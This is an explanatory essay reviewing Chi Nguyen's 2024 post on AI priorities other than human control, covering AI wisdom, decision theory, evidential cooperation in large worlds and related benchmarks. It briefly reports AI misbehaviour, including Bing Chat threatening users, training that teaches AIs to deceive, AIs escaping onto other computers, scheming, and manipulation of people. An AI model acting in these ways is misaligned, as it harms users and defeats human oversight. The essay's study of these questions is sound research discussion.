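# Chi Nguyen's "AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI"

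## The post's central claim and the case for putting control first

Most research on AI safety aims to keep humans in charge of AI systems that may one day be far more capable than people. Chi Nguyen's *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* (2024) lists other things to work on. Nguyen published the list on 3 March 2024 on LessWrong, where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. She claims that a great deal of value remains at stake whether or not humans keep control of AI, and that some of the work to secure it has to happen before or as advanced AI arrives.

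Nguyen is an independent researcher who works with Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper on making AI systems reason safely about decision theory and acausal interactions (those between agents who can neither affect nor observe each other). She previously worked on hiring, community building and grantmaking for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to reduce suffering risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). She studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford. She was still interested in acausal dynamics in October 2026, when she posted a video on why they are important.

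Nguyen describes the post as a quick distillation of years of conversations, and says it is neither rigorous nor an attempt to report expert consensus. She also warns that her worldview takes acausal cooperation very seriously, though she calls the idea extremely speculative. In acausal cooperation, agents who can never meet still cooperate because their decisions are similar or because they reason about each other. Some items on the list matter much less to a reader who gives this idea no weight, but others, such as keeping malevolent people away from powerful AI, matter just as much.

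Nguyen uses "human-controlled AI" to mean advanced AI that does what some humans intend. Uncontrolled AI is advanced AI that humans can no longer direct or correct. The usual route to control is intent alignment, which means that the AI tries to do what its operators want, whether or not that is good. An intent-aligned AI with a cruel operator would try to be cruel. Safety researchers accept this limitation partly because, as Nguyen puts it, controlling AI seems much easier than making AI that does what is morally good.

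### If humans keep control, and if they lose it

If control succeeds, some group of humans will direct the most powerful AI on Earth, and Nguyen doubts that it will be a good group. As far as she can see, the processes that now put people in power do not select the wisest or the most moral. The record of humanity as a whole does not reassure her either. Her example is factory farming, a very large and unnecessary harm.

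A bad start would matter less if people reliably reached better views later. Nguyen worries that moral progress may instead be path-dependent, meaning that its outcome depends on early choices that are hard to reverse. If so, the assumptions of whoever holds power when advanced AI arrives could shape what people believe long afterwards. She grants that reasonable people disagree about this and claims only "a decent chance" that progress is very path-dependent.

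Superhuman AI might speed up moral progress and help humanity preserve it, but it would also bring new difficulties. *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a period in which AI compresses a century of technological progress into a few years and humanity faces hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. Its "grand challenges" include new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, races for resources in space, and digital beings who deserve moral consideration. Nguyen, who had drawn on William MacAskill's earlier remarks about such challenges, also considers more remote ones. Enforcing norms, or even communicating, may be extremely hard across galactic distances. Meeting aliens, or just expecting to, could lead to conflict and change humanity's priorities. She thinks humanity might make decisions that affect these problems soon after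 it develops advanced AI.

Nguyen argues that there is still something to fight for if control fails, though many people assume otherwise. An uncontrolled AI may meet alien life, and we might care a lot about how it treats that life. The AI's values might be merely strange or actively terrible, and work done beforehand could change which is more likely. She adds that anyone who takes acausal cooperation seriously has a reason to want Earth's AI to be a good partner in it.

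Nguyen's case depends on people being able to influence how an AI behaves after it escapes control. She argues that developers can do this beforehand, during training, and that some traits that lead to good behaviour may be about as easy to train as obedience. Informally, she suggests trying many simple interventions for desirable features, including intent alignment, and hoping that one works.

How far this helps depends on why obedience failed. If each trait succeeds or fails independently, a disobedient AI is as likely to be kind as an obedient one. But if obedience failed because developers' methods cannot reliably instil any disposition, kindness will probably have failed too. The argument also assumes that AIs pick up attitudes from their training. One reader on LessWrong pointed out that this assumption fits poorly with the older picture of an AI that has a single goal and adopts whatever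 beliefs serve it.

Nguyen first writes that the things worth fighting for without human control might be almost as important as control, or more important. She then notes that people have written less about uncontrolled worlds. Her best guess is that this neglect reflects a real difference in importance, but she calls that guess historically very unstable and would like to see more work on the topic anyway. The "perhaps as important" in her title therefore seems to be based mainly on the case in which humans stay in control.

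### What is on the list

The table gives each item with the situation in which Nguyen thinks it matters most.

| Item | Where it matters most | Nguyen's doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Making AIs, and the humans who rely on them, wiser | With human control, though she thinks acausally cooperative AI would be good either way | Has no great ideas for governance; cannot tell whether wiser AI helps or harms if humans lose control |
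| Making AI compatible with other intelligent life, chiefly through preferences that are easy to satisfy | Without human control | Rival definitions rank the same preferences differently; hopes people with more technical skill have better ideas |
| Bargaining methods that leave nobody worse off | With human control | Sees open questions about credibility and about how the methods could backfire |
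| Shaping AI personality and avoiding the worst traits, such as spite | Without human control, at least for spite | Mostly defers to other people's proposals |
| Avoiding harm from the way developers train AIs | When control fails, because some training might make the failure worse | Unsure how realistic reversed goals are; calls the arguments about mistreating AIs highly speculative |
| Reducing human malevolence | With human control, because of misuse | Sets aside its effect on whether humans keep control at all |
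| Surveys of public opinion | Neither in particular | Expects surveys to be "probably kind of bad" |

The list has no separate items for suffering risks or the sentience of AI systems. It covers suffering under conflict, spite and reversed goals, and sentience under the treatment of AIs in training. About half the items apply mainly to worlds without human control, more than Nguyen's own guess about their importance would suggest. This may be because she said she would give extra attention to less discussed issues.

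Nguyen ends with a plea for surveys, which she labels an unconfident rant. She had noticed that claims about how "normal people" will react to AI often influence strategy, and that the people making them are mostly guessing. Many of them rarely talk to anyone outside AI safety. She thinks that, on average, they failed to predict how open the public would be to safety arguments in the year or so before she wrote, or how many policy opportunities would appear, though she had not checked their record systematically. She wants more research, especially qualitative research, on what the public and particular key groups think now and how they might respond to future events. She admits that people are bad at predicting their own reactions, but her argument only requires that asking them work better than guessing.

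### Earlier work on the same question

Nguyen presents her list as an addition to existing work, much of which it overlaps. The most similar work is a series by Lukas Finnveden, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published two months earlier, on 3 January 2024. Forethought's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (2024) collects his proposals in four areas: governance during explosive technological growth, epistemics (how people come to hold correct and well-considered beliefs), the sentience and rights of digital minds, and backup plans together with cooperative AI. Finnveden thanks Nguyen, among others, for helpful comments, and he sorts the work roughly as she does. Most of his projects would be valuable even if aligned AI were guaranteed, and some would be especially valuable if misaligned AI, which has aims its developers did not intend, were inevitable.

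Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) anticipates Nguyen's argument about uncontrolled AI in its backup plans. It makes the point that if people fail to build aligned AI, and then fail to keep misaligned systems out of power, they could still have strong preferences about those systems' dispositions. One of Finnveden's favourite projects is to study how AI personalities generalise, to find properties that are easy to influence. This is more cautious than trying many traits and hoping some work, because the first step is to find out which traits respond to training at all.

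The Center on Long-Term Risk had by then spent many years working to reduce AI-induced suffering by means other than alignment. MacAskill, a philosopher and a founding figure of effective altruism, had just announced in a short forum post (a "quick take") that he would concentrate on improving futures with human-controlled AI and leave it to others to make control more likely. Holden Karnofsky had discussed many of the same topics in a blog post, *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*. Besides misaligned AI, his list includes power imbalances, how people use early AI systems, new forms of intelligent life, policies and norms that might persist through rapid change, and the speed of AI development.

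### The argument for control first

Karnofsky considered all these issues but still made misaligned AI his top priority. His simplest reason is that the other issues seem irrelevant if AI systems defeat humanity. Nguyen disputes this in her argument about uncontrolled AI, but her own guess about importance concedes much of the point. Karnofsky also thinks misalignment is likely by default. Developers train AI by trial and error, and when the people judging its answers are confused or misinformed, they reward wrong answers and unintentionally train the AI to deceive. He sees real hope of avoiding the danger, because the odds improve as more people understand it.

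Karnofsky's other reason is that people know little about what to aim for on issues other than control. Today's answers about which digital entities should have rights, or which AI applications should come first, may not hold up in a radically different world. He feels confident of only two broad ideas, that it is bad if AI systems defeat humanity to pursue their own goals and that it is good if good decision-makers make the key decisions. He has trouble applying even the second. He has watched rival developers each say that they are helping the world by trying to build powerful AI first.

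This objection applies more strongly to some of Nguyen's items than to others. Nobody can confidently train an AI to have easily satisfied preferences while there are still conflicting definitions of which preferences count. Reducing spite in AI systems and the number of malevolent people in charge of them are much safer goals, because it is hard to imagine wise people ever regretting them.

Putting control first also requires some optimism about what humans will do with it, and Karnofsky is moderately optimistic. He argues that as humanity grew richer and more capable over the last couple of centuries, health improved and hunger and violence declined. He also thinks most people would like to be generous and fair if it required little sacrifice, and that growing capability reduces the sacrifice required. He guesses, without much confidence, that life in the far future will probably be better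 than life today, though he worries about authoritarian rule and ruthless competition. In a footnote, he excludes animals from the claim that life has improved, which leaves out factory farming, Nguyen's main evidence against trusting humanity with control.

### Is control only a means?

In April 2024 two commenters on the post, Zar Amareis and Daniel Friedrich, debated the purpose of control. Amareis called control a proxy for good outcomes for humans and other sentient beings, and asked why anyone should insist on it if those outcomes were available without it. Friedrich agreed that control is a proxy and said this is also the mainstream view in AI safety. In his account, developers should first build an AI that reliably does tasks in the way people meant them, then let it shape the world according to the wisest interpretation of morality it can find. Amareis had recommended AI that embraces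 "universal loving care", and Friedrich suspected that the two proposals, if worked out formally, would lead to the same AI.

Friedrich's reply is good because it makes obedience a means to everything else Nguyen wants. People who are unsure what is right don't have to decide before they build an AI. Friedrich also doubted that good values would appear without explicit effort, and pointed to Microsoft's Bing Chat. It threatened users even though it had probably gone through six months of training on human feedback and was instructed to be helpful and positive. Friedrich admitted that this was a toy example. It also counts against plans that rely on obedience, since Bing Chat disobeyed its instructions by threatening users.

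The plan works only if whoever controls the AI wants its moral guidance and accepts that guidance when it is unwelcome, so it still matters which humans are in control. Amareis complained that Nguyen's discussion of that question left out democracy, and feared that a few major powers with control of advanced AI would entrench their rule, much as nuclear weapons entrench the difference between states that have them and those that do not. Friedrich proposed that existing democratic institutions track who has enough computing power to build the most advanced models, and require independent tests before developers scale them up. Amareis found governing computing power repulsive in principle. Timing is another difficulty, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that humanity cannot always delegate the grand challenges to future AI systems.

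Amareis made a stronger point, that an AI with somewhat better philosophical reasoning or somewhat less demanding goals may already do some good, whereas people who work on control often talk as if a single failure would doom everyone. Friedrich's concern about self-improvement makes such partial success less reassuring. Once an AI can do an AI developer's work, it may improve itself repeatedly, and good values help only if they survive that process.

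The two aims can also conflict. Amareis observed that AIs free to revise their own motives would be harder to control. On her first item, Nguyen concedes that exposing AIs to difficult philosophy during training could also make them harder to control.

A commenter on LessWrong expected control to fail unless there is some mathematical secret to alignment, and remarked that *Homo erectus* did not benefit from everything *Homo sapiens* later invented. The commenter also would not trust any government, committee or democratic vote with permanent control of AI, and argued that if humans are going to end up as something like pets, they should try to create kind owners who respect consent. On this view, an AI's moral and philosophical quality matters most when humans have lost control, but Nguyen cannot tell whether greater wisdom would help in that case.

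In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a thread of brief forum posts, Barnett rejects the preference for human values over AI values that most of the others share. He finds it largely arbitrary from an impartial moral standpoint. He would see value in satisfying an AI's preferences even if he strongly disagreed with them, and he doubts that human nature is kinder than an unaligned AI. His position depends on AIs having preferences that count morally. Nguyen does not go nearly as far, because her hope for uncontrolled AI is that its values will be closer to ours.

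### MacAskill's case for wider work

MacAskill (2025) had meanwhile developed his own argument for widening the field. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, posted on 10 October 2025, he urged the effective altruism movement to take on the whole transition to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any cognitive task as well as an expert human. He wanted the movement to keep working on AI safety, pandemics, global health and farm animals, and to add AI character, the welfare and rights of AIs, AI-driven persuasion, human coups with the help of AI, space governance, suffering risks and several other causes. AI character and suffering risks are close to Nguyen's concerns. MacAskill's list, which he calls illustrative, does not include acausal cooperation, so the case for looking beyond control does not depend on her most speculative belief.

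MacAskill judges that the AGI-related areas other than technical alignment and pandemics are, taken together, at least as important as those two. They are also far more neglected. A technical safety researcher could start at around $1 million a year, including equity, at some employers, while many of the other areas had almost no route in for newcomers. He suggested that about 15 per cent of people in the movement should work mainly outside its classic causes for now, rising to 30 per cent or more. An early commenter objected that he was judging the movement too much by its new ideas and too little by what its charities and campaigns achieve. MacAskill answered that he did not value intellectual progress for its own sake, and that a movement that picks the wrong priorities loses much of the good it could have done.

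Nguyen mainly cautions that the new areas cannot yet absorb many people. They lack the organisations and fellowships that AI safety has, and most of those interested would have to build careers elsewhere and switch later. Nguyen also accepts that the post's main arguments may look very weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely, but reports that several people with much higher estimates than Nguyen's agree to varying degrees. The wider work is less valuable if AGI is only about three years away.

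For students, though, he thinks timing is a reason to work on the other problems. A typical twenty-year-old in a university group would need about three years before they could contribute to AI safety, so they would start in 2028 at best. By then the chance to influence alignment may be nearly over, while many of the other problems would still be open.

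## Whether making AI wiser can wait

If humans keep control of AI, Nguyen most wants AIs and the people who rely on them to become wiser. She uses "wisdom" to mean high-quality moral reflection and philosophical caution more than skill at forecasting. Forecasting could help, though, for example by showing where a line of moral argument is likely to lead before anyone commits to it. Her worry about path dependence applies here too, because humanity may settle its hardest philosophical questions with advice from AIs.

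Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, a team of psychologists and computer scientists, define wisdom differently in *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024), as a set of strategies for problems that analysis cannot solve, such as those with conflicting values or unknowable odds. They stress metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. In one of their examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague because she recognises that he knows more about a patient's history. AIs often lack this humility and invent an answer when they don't know one. This definition puts less weight on morality than Nguyen's, but it includes much of the caution she wants. It is also easier to test whether an AI admits ignorance than whether its moral views are good.

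### Three ways to make AI wiser

Nguyen describes three technical approaches. The most valuable, if it worked, would be to prepare AIs for difficult, high-stakes philosophy in general. Developers could include topics such as infinite ethics (how to compare outcomes when the universe may contain infinite value) in training, so that an AI does not first encounter them after deployment and react unpredictably. They could also train AIs to notice when a question has little data and the answer rests on intuition, and to defer to humans on such questions, perhaps even to particular humans.

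A more modest approach is to improve AIs' reasoning on chosen topics, such as how to make decisions and when to avoid information. The easiest approach is to steer AIs directly towards particular views, but Nguyen trusts this least and regards it as a possible last resort. On decision theory, for instance, nobody knows which view is correct, or whether any is.

Developers already steer AIs to some extent, whether they mean to or not. Nguyen worries that developers, or the contractors who rate an AI's answers during training, may build in their own assumptions, a subtler problem than the AI-produced propaganda Finnveden had written about. She compares a "woke" model, one that emphasises loyalty and rule-following, and one that always recommends extreme honesty. She finds it plausible that humanity's future depends on arbitrary differences like these, and suggests it might be possible to require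 developers to train AIs to be extremely epistemically virtuous, meaning scrupulous about how they form and share beliefs.

Someone would have to decide what counts as virtuous, and that person has assumptions too. Nguyen gives extreme honesty as one example of an arbitrary slant. Developers can retrain a model when they notice a bias, so the early assumptions last only if they change what people later want from AI. That could happen if most people came to rely on a few similar systems for advice, but nobody knows how likely that is.

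### When it is better not to know

Nguyen's most unusual concern is that AIs could harm people by telling them the truth. She expects people with access to a superhuman AI to lack the foresight to avoid dangerous information. Her main example is an agreement to share risk, which works only while both parties are uncertain.

Suppose Alice and Bob each hold 100, and each has an independent 50 per cent chance of losing it all. They can agree in advance that if only one loses, the other will hand over half. Suppose also that each values money at its square root, so 100 is worth 10 and 50 is worth about 7.1. Without the deal, each has an expected value of 5. With it, there is a one-quarter chance that both keep their money (worth 10 each), a one-half chance that they share 100 (about 7.1 each), and a one-quarter chance that both end up with nothing, so the expected value rises to about 6.0 each.

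If Alice can find out beforehand whether she will lose, she will join only when she knows she will lose. In those cases Bob either shares his 100 with her or has nothing himself, so he expects only about 3.5. He does better alone, so he refuses if he knows that Alice has looked.

| Situation | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Deal, and neither looks | 6.0 | 6.0 |
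| Alice looks in secret and joins only if she will lose | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Alice looks and Bob knows it | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Alice's main problem is that Bob knows whether she looked. In ordinary life he can often see whether cheating would be easy but not whether she cheated, so her choice doesn't affect what he does and she is tempted to look. Nguyen sees good reasons to think such cheating is very hard to hide in acausal cooperation, but says the details are beyond the scope of her post. A likely reason is that the parties never observe each other and must work out how the other decides. If Bob can predict Alice's reasoning well enough to cooperate with her, he can probably predict whether she would look. If they cooperate because they think alike, her decision to look is evidence that he has looked too. A civilisation that learned too much too quickly could therefore lose the chance of a deal,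 and it could not unlearn what it knew.

A reader on LessWrong objected that Nguyen gives too little detail in this part of the post to show how she reached her conclusion, and suggested adding more or citing references. The objection is fair, because the arithmetic shows only that a deal fails when one party is known to have looked. Any conclusion about future AI depends on a step she leaves out.

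Looking may also be harmless if Alice reliably keeps to the plan she would have chosen beforehand, because Bob then has no reason to refuse. Nguyen mentions a view that relies on this kind of reasoning, that true information can never harm someone who responds to it rationally. She finds it somewhat plausible but would not bet on it. If it is correct, developers could train AIs to keep to such plans and would not need to restrict what the AIs learn.

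### The case for leaving philosophy to AI

The main reason to put this work off is that an aligned AI should eventually do philosophy better than people can. Researchers who work on infinite ethics today have less time to make sure that such an AI is safe, and the AI could later do the same philosophy in seconds.

The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, gives several reasons for optimism. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet they ended up able to do some philosophy, so developers who aim directly at clear thinking should do better. Philosophy needs few experiments, so progress could be fast. Advanced AI would also provide an enormous amount of intellectual labour for devising better methods. Bentham's Bulldog sees about a 60 per cent chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, and expects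 AIs to come closer than humans even if they fall short. But careful reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs consistent, in which case an AI that started from the wrong intuitions would remain wrong.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, makes a more guarded version of this argument in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of the philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection. He worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. Even so, he thinks humanity needs to take only the next few steps well, without seeing the whole path. Much dangerous behaviour, such as killing people or escaping onto other computers, can be recognised without sophisticated philosophy. Like Friedrich, he would start with safe AIs and leave the harder questions until those AIs can help.

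### DiGiovanni's reply

Anthony DiGiovanni, who had commented on Nguyen's post before she published it, took up the deferral argument in June 2025. He imagines two copies of an aligned AI deciding whether to trade with distant superintelligences. The AI excels at everything on which it can get objective feedback. One copy estimates a probability of 0.213 that a certain kind of superintelligence makes decisions the way it does. The other asks why it trusts the principles behind that number. The first replies that those principles have produced accurate forecasts in many settings, but it cannot explain why that is a reason to follow them in a setting unlike any of those. The copies then try to "idealise" their developers' views on the matter, and find that they do not know what idealising means.

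The story illustrates what DiGiovanni calls wisdom concepts, which meet two conditions. A person's view of the concept affects what they would count as a catastrophic mistake, and there is no clear objective way to check whether that view is correct. He lists eight areas:

- what makes philosophical reasoning good
- what makes beliefs rational
- what kinds of thing are fundamentally real
- how to act when there are possibilities one has never thought of
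- how agents with limited computing power should reason
- what to infer from the fact of one's own existence and observations
- how to make decisions
- what to do when unsure which values or standards are right

DiGiovanni argues that people cannot leave all of this to AI, because the first AIs they consult will already have attitudes to these concepts and will pass them on to their successors. He calls the likely result "garbage in, garbage out". A perfectly intent-aligned AI might have the right attitudes by definition, but people cannot conclude that an AI is perfectly aligned just because it has not seized power. It could be harmless and excel at every task people can check, and still approach questions they can't check in ways that its developers would reject if they understood them.

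One of Nguyen's examples shows how a mistake could become permanent. An AI promises to do whatever a maximally wise version of itself would have wanted at the outset, and defines "maximally wise" partly by its current method of assigning probabilities. Later it decides the method is flawed, but its promise still binds it to the old one.

He also considers handing the questions to a large population of simulated human minds instead. Early choices could influence which humans are simulated, and competition between groups could favour philosophical views for reasons other than their merit.

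One LessWrong commenter thought the list mostly summarised what people on the site were already discussing. DiGiovanni agreed that, with a couple of exceptions, users had not overlooked the topics. His less obvious claim is that the topics matter before AIs take over the thinking.

DiGiovanni makes a good case that people who hand philosophy to an AI also hand over some starting attitudes. It is much less clear whether they can improve those attitudes now. If nobody can check which attitudes are correct, it is hard to tell whether this year's research has improved them, and DiGiovanni leaves open how much of this work to do. Bad attitudes also persist only if something prevents people from correcting them. As long as humans keep control and make no irreversible choices, they can retrain an AI whose philosophy turns out badly, provided they notice. His argument therefore gives more support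 to keeping early AIs from making binding commitments than to settling eight areas of philosophy in advance.

Manipulation is a stronger example of something that cannot wait. Carlsmith points out that people would use advanced AIs to study these questions, and those AIs would already be able to manipulate them. Nobody has a good account of where legitimate persuasion ends. An AI meant to behave well could not always ask people, because the situation might be too complicated to explain or there might be too little time. Its phrasing of the question might also determine their answer. If AIs shape what people think, people may never notice that anything needs correcting.

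### Wei Dai on metaphilosophy

Wei Dai made a broader case for early work years before Nguyen's post, and she credits him. He wants people to understand metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. Engineers can push AI hard on technical problems because experiments reveal mistakes. Philosophy has no such check, so AI may speed up technology much more than the thinking needed to use technology well. Companies also have more reason to pay for technical skill than for philosophical skill. If an AI seemed to help with philosophy, people who did not understand philosophical method could not tell whether it was misleading them.

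In a long exchange of comments, a more optimistic researcher questioned whether any of this requires work now. The researcher argued that a controllable AI could help with metaphilosophy later unless the problem is too hard for AI, which would be no reason to expect humans to solve it first. The researcher also expected AIs to have roughly the same mix of abilities as humans, and noted that they could learn from the large amount of philosophical writing on the internet. Dai replied that nobody understands why humans acquired their philosophical ability. He said AIs might acquire it too, but thought it risky to count on that. The researcher agreed that this was a strong argument.

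### Measuring and training philosophical reasoning

Some evidence on this dispute has since appeared. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, including Nguyen, 2026) combines three tests of reasoning on questions that experiments and proofs cannot settle. In the largest, a model rates 1,461 arguments made against 560 short texts on topics such as philosophy and AI risk. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that the score is the correlation between the model's ratings and those of human experts. Another test checks consistency, for example whether a model ever rates two claims as more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. The third covers decision theory.

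In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the combined index, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores had risen at a roughly steady rate since late 2024. Nguyen warned in March 2024 that language models were quite bad at decision theory, but by August 2026 Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of the decision theory questions correctly, where guessing would give 40 per cent. This supports Dai's critic on whether AIs can learn such skills at all, but it doesn't show whether their lead in technical skills is still growing.

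The index is less useful for assessing DiGiovanni's worry. One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so a high score means close agreement with a small group of experts. The decision theory test also includes 130 questions about which approach a model favours. These cover the attitudes that DiGiovanni expects to persist, but as Epoch AI notes, they have no objectively correct answers and do not count towards the score. Tests of moral competence have a similar gap. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that such tests focus mainly on whether models match human judgements about carefully chosen cases, which may reveal little about how the models reason.

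Training methods are less developed. Carlsmith suggests collecting examples of people applying a principle to a new situation they actually face, since academic papers rarely show this. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, and that those AIs then grade more capable ones, and so on. This works only if each grader can recognise philosophy better than its own.

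Bentham's Bulldog also describes a plan by Carl Shulman to train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, find out which does best on questions with checkable answers, and then trust it on the rest. DiGiovanni's imaginary AIs could not justify that last step. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that good methods for the two kinds of question may differ, but doubts that anyone can get much closer to a guarantee.

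Philosophers have begun to build their own tools. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) describes Pensatura, a working prototype he is developing with Caleb Ontiveros. It breaks an answer into arguments with explicit premises, records objections, and runs proof-checking software on arguments that can be formalized. Readers can then see which premises a conclusion depends on, though a valid argument may still start from a bad premise. In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) expects AI to drive a significant part of philosophical research, but reports that journals are receiving many AI-generated papers of dubious quality.

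Better philosophical reasoning could also make AI more dangerous. williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, argues that current AIs are already somewhat misaligned, and that weakness at this kind of reasoning is a large part of what keeps them from scheming (hiding their aims while working towards them). The researchers williawa is answering take the danger seriously but expect better reasoning to speed up safety work more than it speeds up scheming. Nobody yet has good measurements of either effect. The objection applies most strongly to making AIs better at philosophy in general, which Nguyen thinks would be most valuable, and much less to training them to recognise uncertain questions and defer to humans on them.

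## Cooperation with distant civilisations and preferences that are easy to satisfy

What an AI does depends on its beliefs and how it makes choices, as well as on its values. Nguyen wants developers to think about an AI's decision theory, the rule it uses to choose based on its beliefs and values. Two AIs with identical values could treat distant civilisations very differently if they follow different decision theories. She thinks differences in anthropic theory, which covers what an AI should infer from the fact that it exists, may have the same effect.

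Philosophers often compare decision theories on Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor offers you a clear box holding $1,000 and a sealed box. The predictor has put $1 million in the sealed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Under causal decision theory, you choose by what an act causes. Your choice can no longer change what is in the boxes, so you take both. Under evidential decision theory, you choose by what an act is evidence for. People who take only the sealed box nearly always find the million, so you take only that box. Functional decision theory, which is popular on LessWrong, also favours taking one box. Under this theory, you choose as if setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it runs, including in the predictor's model of you.

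The theories also disagree about a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of yourself. You do better by defecting, whatever your copy does, so causal decision theory favours defecting. But you and your copy will almost certainly make the same choice, and you both do better if you both cooperate than if you both defect, so evidential and functional decision theory favour cooperating.

### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

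Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, extended this reasoning from copies to strangers. He starts from what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, the idea that cooperating with a sufficiently similar opponent makes it more likely that the opponent cooperates too. He adds that, according to modern physics, we probably live in a very large universe or multiverse. It would contain many agents who reason much as we do, most of them too far away for any signal to reach. If we give some weight to those agents' values, that is evidence that they give some weight to ours. The proposal is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

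Suppose civilisations A and B have different values. Each can produce 10 units of value by its own standards and nothing by the other's, or it can compromise and produce 7 units by each side's standards. If both compromise, each gets 14, compared with 10 if neither does. Let q be the probability that B compromises if A does, and r the probability that B compromises if A does not. A then expects 7 + 7q from compromising and 10 + 7r from serving only itself, so evidential reasoning favours compromise when 7(q − r) > 3, which means q must exceed r by more than about 0.43. A causal reasoner sets q equal to r because A cannot affect B, and so never compromises.

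| A's estimates | A expects if it compromises | A expects if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0.9, r = 0.1 | 13.3 | 10.7 |
| q = 0.7, r = 0.3 | 11.9 | 12.1 |
| q = 0.5, r = 0.5 | 10.5 | 13.5 |

A gap of 0.43 is a lot to expect between strangers, but much weaker correlations can be enough if there are many civilisations. Suppose a million civilisations share A's values and another million share B's. Suppose also that A's compromising raises the probability of compromise by 0.002 for each civilisation that shares its values and by 0.001 for each that does not. A should then expect about 2,000 more compromises among civilisations with its own values, losing 3 units from each, and about 1,000 more among civilisations with B's values, gaining 7 units from each. It gains 7,000 units and loses 6,000, so compromising is slightly better. A's own sacrifice of 3 units hardly matters, and A would still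 gain if both correlations were ten times weaker. With equal numbers on each side, A gains if its correlation with civilisations that have different values is more than three-sevenths as strong as its correlation with those that share its values.

An agent A can be helped by agents other than the ones it helps. Suppose A can help only B, B can help only C, and C can help only A. If all three think alike, A's decision to help is evidence that C will help too. Their options can also differ, as long as each sees itself as deciding whether to help others who reason this way.

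We don't know what distant agents value, but Oesterheld argues that we can get at least weak evidence about it. He recommends promoting ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection, and making sure that our descendants, who will be better at working out how to help, take part. Nguyen reports that some people who have thought hard about acausal cooperation think that making future AIs practise ECL, whether or not humans control them, would be very beneficial and reasonably tractable. She knew of no single report that examined the case in depth. She had started one but put it aside, at least for a while.

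### Which agents decide as we do?

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that ECL should change what humans and early AIs do, and probably what advanced superintelligences do. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents' choices plausibly correlate much more with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. On this model, because A and B in the two-civilisation example want different things, q is close to r and there is no case for compromise.

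If A's compromise raises the probability of compromise by 0.01 among civilisations that share its values and by only 0.001 among the others, A should expect to lose about 30,000 units and gain 7,000. A larger universe would not make the compromise worthwhile, because adding more civilisations of both kinds multiplies the loss as well as the gain.

In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (June 2023), Jim Buhler explains why correlation and values might go together. He points out that someone who has just eaten lunch is obviously more likely to decide in step with herself before lunch than with a random alien who also accepts ECL. Buhler compares this to animals, which usually look and behave alike because they share ancestors, and only rarely because they evolved the same form separately. Similarly, agents whose decisions match probably have a common origin, which also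 shapes what they value.

Buhler also thinks these correlations are fragile. Someone's mood, or who tells her about an argument, could change her conclusion enough that it no longer matches her counterparts'. Even if she has counterparts with different values, she would find it very hard to work out what those values are. She is then more likely to make sacrifices for nothing than to gain from a trade, so Buhler thinks she should pursue her original goals. He warned when he published the piece that it may not reflect his current views and that he stated its claims more strongly than he believed them.

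The objection concerns a central part of how supporters apply the idea. *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, for example, relies on the principle that people sympathetic to ECL should benefit the values of those whose decisions might correlate with theirs. If those others mostly share their values already, the principle gives them no reason to act differently.

Supporters reply that if one way of making decisions is correct, or just more successful than others, agents with very different origins should arrive at it. They also think rough guesses about distant agents' values are useful, since most agents who think about ECL would probably like more resources and opportunities to trade. Nguyen believes that our decisions correlate strongly enough with those of agents who have different values, but she accepts that the ratio is highly contested.

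The reply from convergence is insufficient because agents can agree on a decision theory and still disagree about whether ECL should change what they do, as Nguyen and Buhler do. Nobody knows how to measure the ratio, so it would be hard to justify a large sacrifice based on it. Oesterheld's recommendations are easier to defend, because moral reflection and ordinary cooperation are worth promoting even if no distant agent reciprocates. Some ECL research took place at the Center on Long-Term Risk, but the Center's *Overview* of ECL research states that ECL is not currently one of its priorities.

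### What language models know and what they favour

Although Nguyen favours acausally cooperative AI, she would rather make AIs competent at decision theory than push them towards a particular view. She suggests testing whether extra training data improves their reasoning about it, and whether the theory a model endorses affects what it says it would do in concrete situations.

In December 2024, Oesterheld and several colleagues, including Nguyen, published a dataset for this purpose. It is now known as DTBench and supplies the decision theory test in the Conceptual Reasoning Index. According to Cooper and colleagues, Oesterheld wrote the vast majority of its 407 capability questions, which have objectively correct answers, and Cooper checked them all. The remaining questions ask about attitudes.

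*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reprints some sample questions. One attitude question is about the prisoner's dilemma between exact copies. One capability question is whether Alice should wear a sleep mask before she plays Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The mask could make her richer by preventing her from seeing the million, because a good predictor will not put it there if she would take both boxes once she saw it.

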